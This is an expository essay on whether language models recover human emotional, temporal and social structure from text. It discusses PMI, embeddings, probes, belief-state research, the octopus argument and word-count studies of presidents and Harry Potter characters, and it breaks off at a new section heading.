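# Emotional, Temporal and Social Structure in Language, and Whether Language Models Recover Human Psychology from Text

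## What it means for language to encode psychology

Language encodes psychology if the patterns in what people write carry information about what they feel, how they experience time and how they relate to one another. For example, someone who writes that a friend betrayed them will often go on to mention trust and anger. These words appear near one another because of something outside the text, namely that betrayal presupposes trust and tends to make its victims angry. In statistical terms, the writer's feeling is a latent variable, an unobserved cause that makes several words more likely at once. Anyone who counted words across millions of pages could in principle use the pattern to infer some part of its cause. How much can be inferred this way is an open question, which language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made testable because they learn mostly from text.

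### Words and their contexts

Linguists supplied the theory in the 1950s. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, meaning the elements that surround it in use. He observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, while "lawyer" shares only some of them because it rarely appears in sentences about eye examinations. Harris concluded that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution. The idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings is usually called the distributional hypothesis. The British linguist J. R. Firth summarized a related idea in 1957 with the slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

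Textbooks cite Harris and Firth together, but *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) argues from a close reading that they held quite different theories. Harris wanted to describe language without relying on history or meaning. Firth came to linguistics through anthropology and started from the "context of situation", which included people and objects as well as words. This difference matters for psychology because, on Firth's view, a corpus (a body of collected text) preserves only part of a word's context. For "betrayed", it might record the neighbouring words but not the door that someone slammed while saying them.

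Harris pointed out that a person can have a feeling that the available language does not readily express, and he inferred that the structure of language need not match the structure of subjective experience. He claimed only that the distribution of words correlates with their meaning.

Co-occurrence is easy to confuse with similarity. Two words co-occur when they appear within the same short stretch of text, as "betrayed" and "trust" do, even though neither could replace the other. "Anger" and "rage" are similar, in that one can often replace the other, whether or not they ever appear together. Measuring similarity means comparing all of one word's co-occurrence counts with all of another's, not just counting how often the two words co-occur.

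### Measuring association

Raw counts mislead, because common words co-occur with nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by asking how much more often two words co-occur than chance predicts. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought it into the study of word association in this form:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

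Here P(x, y) is the probability that both words appear in the same window of a few words, and P(x) × P(y) is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently.

In an invented example, a corpus contains 1,000,000 windows. "Betrayed" occurs in 1,000 of them, "trust" in 10,000, and both words in 200. If the two words occurred independently, we would expect them to share 1,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 windows. The actual number is 20 times that, so a window containing "betrayed" is 20 times as likely as the average window to contain "trust". The PMI is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, where each bit stands for a doubling over chance. "Tuesday" also occurs in 10,000 windows but shares only 10 with "betrayed", the number expected by chance, so their PMI is log₂ 1 = 0.

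Real counts look similar but noisier. In 15 million words of Associated Press news from 1987, Church and Hanks found "doctors" 1,105 times, "nurses" 241 times, and "nurses" shortly after "doctors" 30 times. They scored the pair at 10.7 bits. Their way of counting adds 2 bits to every score, so the pair would score about 8.7 bits on the scale of the betrayal example, or about 400 times chance. They ignored pairs that occurred together five or fewer times, because chance can give rare pairs high scores. In the invented corpus, for example, a word that occurs in only one window scores about 10 bits if that window happens to contain "betrayed".

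A high score also doesn't show what caused it. In the agency's 1988 copy, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times. Church and Hanks saw biases "ranging from sexism to syntax" in such asymmetries, but the counts alone don't show whether the order reflects how journalists rank the professions or is just a set phrase.

### From counts to embeddings

Calculating PMI for every pair of words produces a large table with one row per word. A word embedding represents a word with a list of numbers much shorter than such a row, learned from the word's contexts so that words with similar contexts get similar lists. Some embeddings are little more than counts. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, review early work by Redington, Chater and Finch on speech to children, which counted how often each of 150 common words appeared in each of four positions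 around a target word, giving every target a list of 600 numbers. A later analysis of this kind grouped "playdough" with foods because small children eat it and adults' speech to them reflects this.

The program word2vec, by contrast, starts with a list of arbitrary numbers for each word and adjusts them until they are good at predicting which words appear near which. The result is still closely related to counting. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that at the optimum of one popular version of the training, multiplying a word's list by a neighbour's list, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the PMI of the pair minus log k. Here k is the number of random neighbours that the program contrasts with each real one. With k = 5 and natural logarithms, "betrayed" and "trust" from the invented corpus would come out at ln 20 − ln 5,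 about 1.4, and "betrayed" and "Tuesday" at about −1.6. The equality is exact only if the lists are long enough to fit every pair at once. Practical lists are shorter, and the training then favours accuracy on frequent pairs.

An embedding places "betrayed" near other words of injury because of how words co-occur in text. That placement can still reflect feelings if feelings affect which words co-occur, but it also reflects every other influence on word choice.

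### Inside a language model

PMI works with pairs, whereas a language model works with whole passages. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. The model's penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the token the author actually wrote. If the text is "He had betrayed her" and the next word is "trust", a model that gave "trust" a probability of one half gets a penalty of 1 bit, and a model that gave it one in a hundred gets about 6.6 bits. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal settings, often billions of numbers, to reduce the penalty over a vast quantity of text. Nobody labels the emotions in the text or who wronged whom. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, nevertheless think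 it likely that representing people's emotional states helps with the task, and there is a stronger argument that no system could compress human writing well without some model of humans.

As a language model processes a passage, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Activations depend on context, so "trust" produces different ones in "she lost his trust" and in "a charitable trust". A probe is a simple function, usually a weighted sum, that estimates a quantity from the activations. To build a probe for anger, researchers can collect passages with and without an angry character, find the weights that best separate them, and test those weights on new passages. Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations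 for each emotion and subtracted the average across all of them. After some cleaning, the result is an emotion vector, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to one emotion concept.

A probe should be simple because a powerful enough one could work out the anger itself, and its success would then reflect its own computation rather than the model's. Even simple probes pick up accidental features of their training data. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to track a speaker's emotion through several kinds of dialogue. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 71% of cases on unseen dialogues in which speakers expressed their feelings naturally. In ordinary documents, however, the passages with the highest scores had little discernible emotional content.

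Psychologists often reduce feelings to two quantities: valence, which is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated or excited it is. Much of the evidence about models relies on these two. Terror and gloom are both unpleasant, but terror is high in arousal and gloom is low. Elation and serenity are both pleasant and differ in the same way. Researchers measure valence and arousal by asking many people to rate words and averaging the answers, and they call the averages norms. Sofroniew and colleagues found the principal components of their emotion vectors, the directions along which the vectors vary most, and compared them with human ratings for the 45 emotion words that had both a vector and a rating. The first component correlated with pleasantness at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two components account for 26% and 15%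 of the variation, so more than half of it lies elsewhere. This is to be expected, because people rarely mistake anger for terror even though both are unpleasant and agitated. The team was not surprised by the match and expected that a simple embedding might show something similar, so the result is more a check on the method than a discovery about large models.

### Four claims that are easy to merge

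Someone who holds that a language model has recovered human psychology may mean any of the following:

1. The structure is present in text: "betrayed" keeps company with "trust" and "anger" more than chance predicts.
2. The structure is decodable from a model: a probe can recover it from the activations.
3. The model uses the structure: it affects what the model writes.
4. The structure is true of people: betrayal does make people angry, whatever they write about it.

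Counting can show that a pattern is present in text, and a probe with good controls can show that the pattern is decodable from a model's activations. Neither method shows that the model uses the pattern, because activations may contain readable information that has no effect on the output. To test for use, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering, in which they add a chosen direction to the activations and observe how the output changes.

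Harris separated the question of whether structure exists in language from the question of whether it exists in speakers. He held that it exists in the language as much as any scientific structure exists in its data. He treated its existence in speakers as a question of fact that the study of distributions does not fully investigate, and he wanted outside evidence, such as association tests or the new expressions that speakers coin. Suppose novelists always describe betrayed characters as enraged, while most real victims go quiet and sleep badly. The link between betrayal and rage would be present in text, a probe could decode it from a model, and the model could use it to write convincing novels, but it would still be a literary convention. The same could happen with folk psychology, the everyday theory by which people explain one another's beliefs, desires and feelings. A model might learn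 the theory perfectly, including its mistakes.

A language model's agreement with human ratings is only partial evidence that it has recovered human psychology from text. A person who rates the word "betrayed" as unpleasant is judging a word, and relies partly on the same patterns of usage that the model learned from. Agreement with something less tied to language, such as what people do in the week after a betrayal, would be stronger evidence.

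Contreras Kallens and Christiansen argue that distributional models capture a community's shared patterns of use and not the mind of any individual, whose mood, bodily history and conversation partner all help to shape a given sentence. They compare this to aerodynamics, which can inform the study of aircraft without being a theory of how engineers design them. They also suggest, as a tentative hypothesis, that languages adapt over generations to the people who learn and use them, so public usage should carry traces of human cognition. If this is right, it supports inferences about people in general much better than inferences about what a particular writer felt at a particular time.

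None of the four claims implies that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues report decodable emotion concepts and effects on behaviour, but they stress that their results do not imply subjective experience.

### What "from text alone" requires

The phrase "from text alone" describes how a system acquired its information. It applies to both a table of word counts and a base model, which is trained only to predict text. A large corpus will contain psychology textbooks and advice columns as well as diaries, and perhaps published tables of word ratings. A base model that links betrayal with anger may have learned the link from many unhappy letters or from a chapter on anger. Both sources are text, but only the letters are evidence about whether feelings leave traces in ordinary writing.

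Most chatbots fit the description less well. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, often relies on people who judge which of several answers is better. Their judgements carry information about what people find kind, cold or upsetting, and the model learns this from the judgements rather than from written text. Anthropic post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play an assistant, so emotion vectors from that model do not by themselves show what a model can learn from text alone. A comparison with the base version of the same model would be better evidence.

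Models can also learn about human psychology from images. A model trained on photographs of weeping faces need not get its whole concept of grief from sentences. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe a system that matched human judgements of word similarity better when it combined word counts with image features than when it used either alone, which suggests that pictures can add information the counts lack.

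Fine-tuning a language model on survey data, meaning further training on people's answers to questionnaires, makes it hardest to tell what the model learned from text when the test is to predict human answers. If a model trains on thousands of responses and then predicts how other people respond, its success reflects the combination of text and responses. Isolating the contribution of text requires running the same test on the model without that training.

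Human data can also enter through the probe. When a probe is fitted to valence norms, human ratings determine its direction, even if the model had no access to them. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this for valence and arousal by extracting the principal components before consulting the ratings, although people had chosen the 171 emotion words.

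## Why predicting text might require a model of people

Training on prediction alone should produce a model of people if such a model improves the predictions. The argument that it does has four steps. First, people's mental states affect which words they write. Second, each state affects many words, so earlier words carry information about later ones. Third, a predictor that tracks the state can use this information to lower its loss, the average penalty for its predictions. Fourth, training lowers the loss, so it favours internal settings that represent the state. The steps become less certain as they go, from the first, which hardly anyone disputes, to the last, which has exceptions.

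### What a hidden state is worth

Imagine a large set of passages. In half of them, a friend has betrayed the main character. After a betrayal, the next word is an angry one with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.1. A model that ignores the betrayal can do no better than give angry words their overall frequency, 0.45, every time. Its average loss is

−0.45 × log₂ 0.45 − 0.55 × log₂ 0.55 ≈ 0.99 bits.

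A model with the right state in every passage would instead use a probability of 0.8 after a betrayal and 0.1 otherwise. Its average loss would be 0.72 bits in the first case and 0.47 bits in the second, or 0.60 bits overall. Knowing the state therefore reduces the loss by about 0.40 bits per passage.

This saving is an upper limit, because the model has to infer the state from clues. If the clues justify 90% confidence either way, the best probability for an angry word is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 in passages that look like betrayals and 0.17 in the rest. The saving falls to 0.24 bits.

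The same example shows how a shared cause makes words in a text depend on each other. Suppose each passage has two places where an angry word could appear, and the probabilities above apply separately to each. Both words will be angry in 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 32.5% of passages. If the words were independent, the figure would be 0.45², or about 20%. Anyone who counted the words would find this excess, even without knowing that betrayal caused it. Researchers have mathematically derived the pattern produced by another latent variable, time.

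### Why prediction is compression

A model's loss on a text is also the length, in bits, of a code for that text. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model. Before each word, both copies produce the same probabilities, so the sender and receiver can use short codes for likely words and long ones for unlikely words. If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, their codes can be 0, 10 and 11. Each code's length in bits is −log₂ of the word's probability, which is the model's penalty for that word. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code is shorter on average when the probabilities are correct. Most probabilities aren't powers of 1/2, but arithmetic coding encodes a whole text at once and comes within about two bits of the total penalty.

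To encode whether each next word is angry in 1,000 of the betrayal passages, the model that ignores the state would need about 993 bits, and the model with the right state would need about 595. It follows mathematically that lower loss means a smaller file, leaving aside the size of the model, which the sender and the receiver must both already have. It does not follow that the smaller file requires a model of people, which is a separate claim.

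### Three versions of the claim

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia (transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He argued that a network can compress the statistical correlations in text really well only by modelling how the text came about, even if it seems to learn only the correlations. He called text "a projection of the world" and said that the network learns about people's hopes, dreams and motivations. His example was a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit, where predicting the name well requires solving the crime.

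Later that month, Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that people have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that "All of those could be deduced from next-token prediction." He was answering the objection that a system trained to imitate people can never surpass them. He argued that a good enough predictor could guess how a person of exceptional ability would behave, even if no such person exists. This claim goes well beyond the coding result, which applies only to text from the same source as the training data.

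*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes writing as a process in which a person with beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate, then produces words. A corpus preserves only the words. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

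To illustrate this, he invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes both sets. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling their authors. A linear probe on the network's activations partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average activations for the first type, 89% of the time it produced only statements which that type believes. Working out the author's type improved the network's predictions because each article had one author, even though the encyclopedia as a whole was inconsistent. He mentions emotion only in a footnote, as one of the more complex influences on real text that his scheme leaves out. Extending the argument from beliefs to feelings is therefore reasonable, but his experiment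 doesn't test it.

Sofroniew and colleagues apply the argument to emotions. They point out that a frustrated customer will phrase replies differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character will make different choices from a calm one. They claim that representing emotions probably helps with prediction, which is much weaker than claiming that prediction requires it.

### The word and the event

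How much weaker depends on how far a model can get without representing the state. Suppose the word "betrayed" appears in every passage with a betrayal and in no others. A model that responds only to the word will reach 0.60 bits, the same loss as a model that represents the betrayal. Their losses would differ only if some passages implied a betrayal without naming it, for example when a man finds his brother's love letters in his wife's desk.

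If one betrayal in ten is of this kind, the word-spotting model's loss is 0.68 bits. It achieves about four fifths of the possible saving without representing betrayal. The pressure to represent the event comes from the remaining 0.08 bits, and the model could reduce even that by also responding to words like "letters" and "desk".

Sutskever's detective novel example has the same weakness. A model that only narrows the culprit down to eight equally likely suspects has a loss of 3 bits on the name, while the book's other words might add several hundred thousand bits. Solving the crime would therefore barely reduce the total loss.

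### Networks that track hidden states

Small rewards may still be enough. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested the general principle with artificial sequences in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They regard Sutskever's intuition as natural but informal, and wanted a testable version. In one of their examples, a source emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A reader who starts partway through doesn't know the source's position in the cycle, but two 1s in a row reveal it, because the second must be the random digit. An ideal reader keeps a probability for each position and updates them all after every symbol. The researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

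They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the output of more complicated sources with hidden states. A linear probe could recover the ideal reader's belief state from the activations. One source had many belief states that gave the same probabilities for the next symbol and differed only in what they implied about later ones. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched differences in next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). Training a network to predict the next symbol can therefore produce representations that also contain information about later symbols.

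These sources contained little else to learn, whereas a model trained on human writing must learn about feelings alongside grammar, topic and everything else. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to that situation. He had a language model write 400,000 short documents while steering it at every token along one of eight directions, switching to another about every 20 tokens. He then trained a small new model on the text alone. A probe on the new model identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the process fully and 12.5% for random guessing. The model learned to track the hidden variable even though each token supplied only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence from it. But this variable affected every word, while an implied betrayal affects a few words in a few passages. The result also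 comes from a single small model, and a control model trained on unsteered text also did better than chance, because the eight directions correspond to features of ordinary text.

Large models can do something similar with new sources introduced in a prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that belief states could be linearly decoded from the activations of six open-source models given sequences from 40 artificial sources, and that the part of the activations encoding these states affected the models' predictions. The hidden states in these experiments were not mental states, so the experiments support the mechanism but don't show whether it works for anger or trust.

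### What low loss guarantees

A low loss does guarantee something about a model's output. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers any test that tries to tell real text from a model's by looking at the text so far and the next k tokens. The test's advantage, meaning how much more often it gives a positive result on one than on the other, is at most

√(k × KL / 2n),

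where n is the length of the text and KL is the model's total excess loss over the best possible, in units called nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the excess is 0.01 nats per token, a test that looks only at the next token has an advantage of at most 7 percentage points. For the next 50 tokens the limit is 50 points, which promises much less.

Two language models that make nearly the same predictions may still represent text differently inside. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a broad class of models that includes standard language models. If two of these models give exactly the same probabilities, and their representations have the same number of dimensions and use all of them, then a linear map turns one model's final representations into the other's. But the paper proves that when the probabilities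 are only close, there may be no such map, even if both models are arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss. Most probes are linear, so a direction for anger in one model may have no counterpart in another model that predicts text equally well.

The proof relies on models that become almost certain of every answer, but good predictors of ordinary prose do not. Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks tended to develop more similar representations in tests on synthetic data. Large language models may therefore have more similar representations than the theorem requires, but this would result from how networks learn, not from low loss.

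The mathematics does not establish the claim in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) that any system that understands and acts through language must represent its uncertainty about hidden states, such as what a speaker meant. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a next-token predictor need not have a belief state in the activations that enter its final step. Shai and colleagues observed this with the source whose belief states often gave the same next-symbol probabilities. The belief state was missing from the last layer, but they could recover it from all the layers together. A transformer can also look back at earlier text, so it may work out that a character is angry each time this matters, without storing the fact in between.

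### Different minds, same text

Even a perfect predictor might model the wrong causes. In the example with two angry words, we assumed that half the passages involve a betrayal and that the probability of an angry word is 0.8 with a betrayal and 0.1 without one. If instead 40% of passages involve a betrayal and the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.16, a single word is still angry 45% of the time and both are angry 32.5% of the time, so nobody could use these frequencies to distinguish the two cases. Longer passages would help, since three words in a row would all be angry about 26% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second.

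Other ambiguities remain however much text there is. Betrayed people in one society might feel rage and write about it, while those in another feel numb but write about rage because it is the custom. If their writing is otherwise the same, both societies produce any given text with the same probability. A model trained on either would learn the same thing, and its loss could not show which society the text came from. Andreas acknowledges that systems learning hidden variables often settle on wrong values when the data don't determine the right ones. He suggests that even a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. The annotations probably would help, but the model would then no longer be learning from text alone.

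Fiction raises the problem in a more ordinary form. A betrayed character in a novel speaks angrily because the novelist believes betrayed people react that way. When novelists are wrong about people, training favours folk psychology, because a model that has learned their mistake will predict their novels better than one that has learned how people actually react.

*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compares language models' predictions of people's health behaviour with those of human raters who read descriptions of the same scenarios. The models did about as well as the raters, but a gap remained between the predictions and real behaviour. The paper attributes this gap to the difference between imagining a behaviour and doing it. We would expect this result if the models had learned how people think other people behave. The descriptions may also have included too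 little detail, since some raters remarked that they needed to know more about the people in the scenarios.

### The octopus and the postage stamp

The objections so far are compatible with text carrying some information about minds. A more radical objection is that text alone cannot teach a system what any word means. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and they place that intent outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies with great accuracy. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place.

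The octopus can manage small talk. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it cannot build one because it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller argue that more eavesdropping would not help, because people constantly form new intentions about a changing world.

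They gave the bear scenario to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give more sensible advice, so the octopus's failure in conversation now looks like a poor guide to what text predictors can do. But chatbots also learn from human feedback and often from images, and good advice about coconuts doesn't show that a system trained only on text could recognize a coconut.

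In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets most of its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that meaning does not depend on what a word refers to. "Justice," for example, has no object to point at. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online and still be a stamp, if someone paid for it so that a letter would be delivered. Text contains clues to these roles because people's concepts shaped the text, just as the moon's movements contain clues to gravity because gravity shaped them. A related idea in psychology, symbol interdependency, is that language itself encodes many relations that people first learn through perception.

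Both sides describe text as a projection, as Sutskever does. Bender and Koller think recovering speakers' intentions from it is hopeless. Piantadosi and Hill draw a comparison with a result in physics that sometimes lets researchers reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a single series of measurements. They conclude that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover from text, and they consider the question empirical. In their moon example, Newton could compare the moon's motion with that of falling objects on Earth. A model trained only on text has nothing outside the text to check against. Piantadosi and Hill also concede that models lack knowledge of the goals and desires that drive people's use of words, which is a large part of what a model of people would need.

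*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The paper also describes Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that words can refer to things because of a community's history of using them. Most of us can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, and the words of a model trained on the community's writing might refer to things in the same way.

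"Anger" is in one respect easier for the octopus than "coconut", because much of the concept lies in its links to betrayal, blame and revenge, which people often write about. But people can also recognize anger in themselves before they have a word for it. A system without that experience could still have part of the concept on Piantadosi and Hill's account, but on Bender and Koller's, a system that had learned only from text would not know what "anger" means, even if it could predict who in a story is about to lose their temper.

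## What word counts alone recover

Bender and Koller disagree with Piantadosi and Hill about how much a learner could recover from text, and counting words is an easy way to find out. Any psychological structure in a table of word counts must come from the text, and researchers can trace a result back to the counts that produced it, which is much harder with a language model.

The cognitive scientist Max Louwerse has done much of this work to test what he calls the symbol interdependency hypothesis, which makes one claim about text and another about how people think. The first is that people draw on what they have perceived when they choose words, so relations among things in the world also appear as relations among words. The second is that listeners can use these relations among words as a shortcut. The words that usually appear near "chair" give them a rough idea of what it means, and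 they imagine an actual chair only when they need more detail.

Louwerse and Zwaan tested the claim about text with cities, on the theory that writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together. They counted how often the names of the 50 largest US cities co-occurred and turned the counts into a map by multidimensional scaling, which places items on a line or a plane so that strongly associated ones lie close together. The map shows which cities are near each other but not which way is north, because flipping or rotating it leaves the distances unchanged. The cities' positions correlated with their real longitude and latitude. Louwerse and Benesh later did the same for Middle-earth, using only the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

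### The order of days, years and presidents

*Time after Time in Words* (Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to time. The researchers measured association in two ways. First, they counted how often two words appeared within five words of each other in a trillion words of text collected by Google. Second, they used latent semantic analysis (LSA) on a much smaller collection of school and college reading. LSA counts how often each word appears in each paragraph and compresses the table of counts into embeddings of about 300 numbers each. The researchers then placed each set of words on a line and compared the order with the true one.

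| Set | Items | Correlation, direct counts | Correlation, LSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 7 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Years 1901 to 2000 | 100 (97 for LSA) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Soviet leaders | 8 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| US presidents | 37 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

With seven items, a correlation of 0.96 means that one pair of neighbouring days was swapped and the rest were in the right order. Because the line can be flipped, even a perfect score would not show whether Tuesday comes before or after Monday. A line also cannot show that Sunday is next to Monday. Researchers have since derived when counts should produce a line and when they should produce a circle.

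The high scores for days, months and years are less impressive than they look, because a lot of text lists them in order. A five-word window can include "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", and the web is full of calendars and timetables. A reader with no experience of weeks could learn the order of the days from a few lists of opening hours. The researchers could have removed such lists and counted again to test whether the order can be recovered from the rest of the text, but they report no such analysis.

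When the researchers placed the words on a plane instead of a line, the second dimension separated Monday to Thursday from Friday to Sunday, and October to March from the warmer months. No calendar groups Friday with the weekend, so this may reflect how people feel about Fridays, or at least what they do on them. For the years, the second dimension formed three clusters, 1901 to 1945, 1946 to 1985 and 1986 to 2000. The researchers took these as evidence that the method was treating "1945" as a date and not just as a number between 1944 and 1946. However, they interpreted all these groupings after seeing them, and some groupings have more mundane causes. In the LSA results for months, the second dimension separated May from the other eleven, probably because "may" is also a common verb.

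Leaders' names make a better test because fewer texts recite them in order. There were only eight Soviet leaders, and a correlation of 0.74 among eight items would arise by chance about 4 times in 100, so the presidents are more informative. Direct counts did poorly on the presidents, perhaps because "Ford", "Grant" and "Bush" have many other meanings on the web. The researchers also gave each shared surname to its first holder, so every "Roosevelt" counted as Theodore, even when it meant Franklin. LSA did much better, as we would expect if presidents of the same period appear in paragraphs about the same wars and laws. Some of those paragraphs presumably came from history textbooks, which are written to teach the order of events. The result therefore shows that text records chronology, but we can learn little from it about people's sense of time, such as whether an afternoon seemed to drag.

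The claim about how people think rests on weaker evidence. Forty students at the University of Memphis saw pairs of names and indicated as fast as they could whether both belonged to US presidents. In half the trials, one name belonged to an actor. How often two presidents' names co-occurred predicted how quickly the students responded, both when the names appeared side by side and when one appeared above the other. The students never had to decide which president came first, although the paper's abstract describes the task as an evaluation of chronology. The researchers showed some pairs in chronological order and others in reverse but report no comparison of the two.

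Another, simpler explanation is that famous presidents' names occur often, and therefore co-occur often, and that people recognize familiar names quickly. The researchers report no predictor other than co-occurrence, so their analysis cannot separate the effect of how often two names appear together from the effect of how often each name appears. They concede that it may not be clear whether people rely on such statistics to judge chronology.

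Earlier work by Raisig and others gave good reason to suspect that language teaches people about time. Students could list the steps of an activity such as scuba diving in the right order without ever having done it. Presumably the students had heard or read about diving, although they could also have seen it in films or reasoned that people put on the tank before getting into the water.

### Who knows whom

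Hutchinson, Datla and Louwerse (2012), in *Social Networks are Encoded in Language*, tested whether word counts could also recover relationships. They took 56 characters from the seven Harry Potter novels and counted how often each pair of names appeared within five words of each other. They compared these counts with a network of the characters that Muckety, a news company, had drawn by hand. Two characters with a direct relationship scored 1, and the score halved with each further step. Harry scored 1 with his friend Ron and a half with Ron's brother Percy, because Harry's link to Percy runs through Ron. The network included enemies as well as friends and relatives, so a high score means that two characters matter to each other, whether they are friendly or hostile.

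The researchers made one map from the counts and another from the network, then measured how well one fitted onto the other, finding a correlation of 0.43. They expected LSA to do better because direct counts are sparse in a text of only 1.3 million words, but its correlation was 0.23, which was not statistically significant. On the LSA map, one character, Ginny Weasley, stood far from the rest. When they removed her and made both maps again, the correlation rose to 0.76.

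There is a technical case for removing Ginny, since a single extreme point can distort a whole map. But she had 19 direct relationships, more than anyone except Harry, and was mentioned only 762 times, compared with 21,781 times for the word "Harry". The researchers also hypothesized that characters with more relationships get more mentions, and across all 56 characters the two had a correlation of 0.72. Ginny is a clear exception, and a method for finding relationships in text ought to handle people who are well connected but seldom mentioned. The figure of 0.76 shows how well the method works with its most conspicuous failure excluded.

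In her master's thesis, *Language Encodes Social Network Information*, Hutchinson (2013) repeated the analysis with two other series and then collected ratings from readers of Harry Potter. For *A Song of Ice and Fire*, she compared the results with a network that fans had built together online.

| Comparison | Characters | Correlation, direct counts | Correlation, LSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twilight*, hand-made network | 21 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
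| *A Song of Ice and Fire*, fans' network | 80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Harry Potter, hand-made network | 56 | 0.43 | 0.23 (0.76 without Ginny) |
| Harry Potter, readers' ratings | 56 | 0.26 | 0.34 (0.32 without Ginny) |

Direct counts did reasonably well on both new series. Hutchinson also checked whether the *Twilight* result depended on halving the score at each step. When she divided it by ten instead, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.67, so the exact figure depends on an arbitrary choice, but the relationship holds with either divisor. For *A Song of Ice and Fire*, the fans' network needed three dimensions, and she made the less comfortable decision to drop the first because it seemed to reflect where characters were in the story rather than how they were related.

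The readers' ratings were the hardest test. Hutchinson recruited 66 people online, excluded 14 who got too many plot questions wrong, and asked the rest to rate from 1 to 6 how closely pairs of characters were related. The correlations were low, and removing Ginny no longer helped. Hutchinson points out that the makers of the networks could consult the books, while her readers worked from memory. For the 14 best-connected characters, whom readers might remember better, the correlations rose to 0.45 for direct counts and 0.63 for LSA. Her explanation is plausible, but she again chose the cases after a disappointing result. *Extracting Social Networks from Language Statistics* (Hutchinson and Louwerse, 2018), a published study of this design, concluded that people's estimates were similar to the computed ones. On the thesis's figures for all 56 characters, however, the LSA map and the readers'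 map share only about 12% of their variation.

Part of the agreement may also come from prominence. Main characters appear often, so their names co-occur with many others, and they have more entries in any network. Hutchinson interprets the first dimension of most of her maps as prominence and the second as the division between friends and adversaries. Two maps could therefore agree partly because Harry is in one place and minor characters are in another on both, even if neither map showed much about who was close to whom. Pointwise mutual information would have corrected for how often each name occurs, but these studies used raw frequencies for the direct counts.

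The method is easy to check on fiction, but the results are hard to generalize to real people. Everything a reader knows about Harry and Ron comes from the books or the films, so the hand-made network and the counts have the same source. Real people have relationships that nobody writes about. Hutchinson expected the method to extend to political leaders in newspapers, but she warned that a news article may mention people together because they share an attribute, such as having resigned, even if they don't know each other.

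### Pleasant words and exciting words

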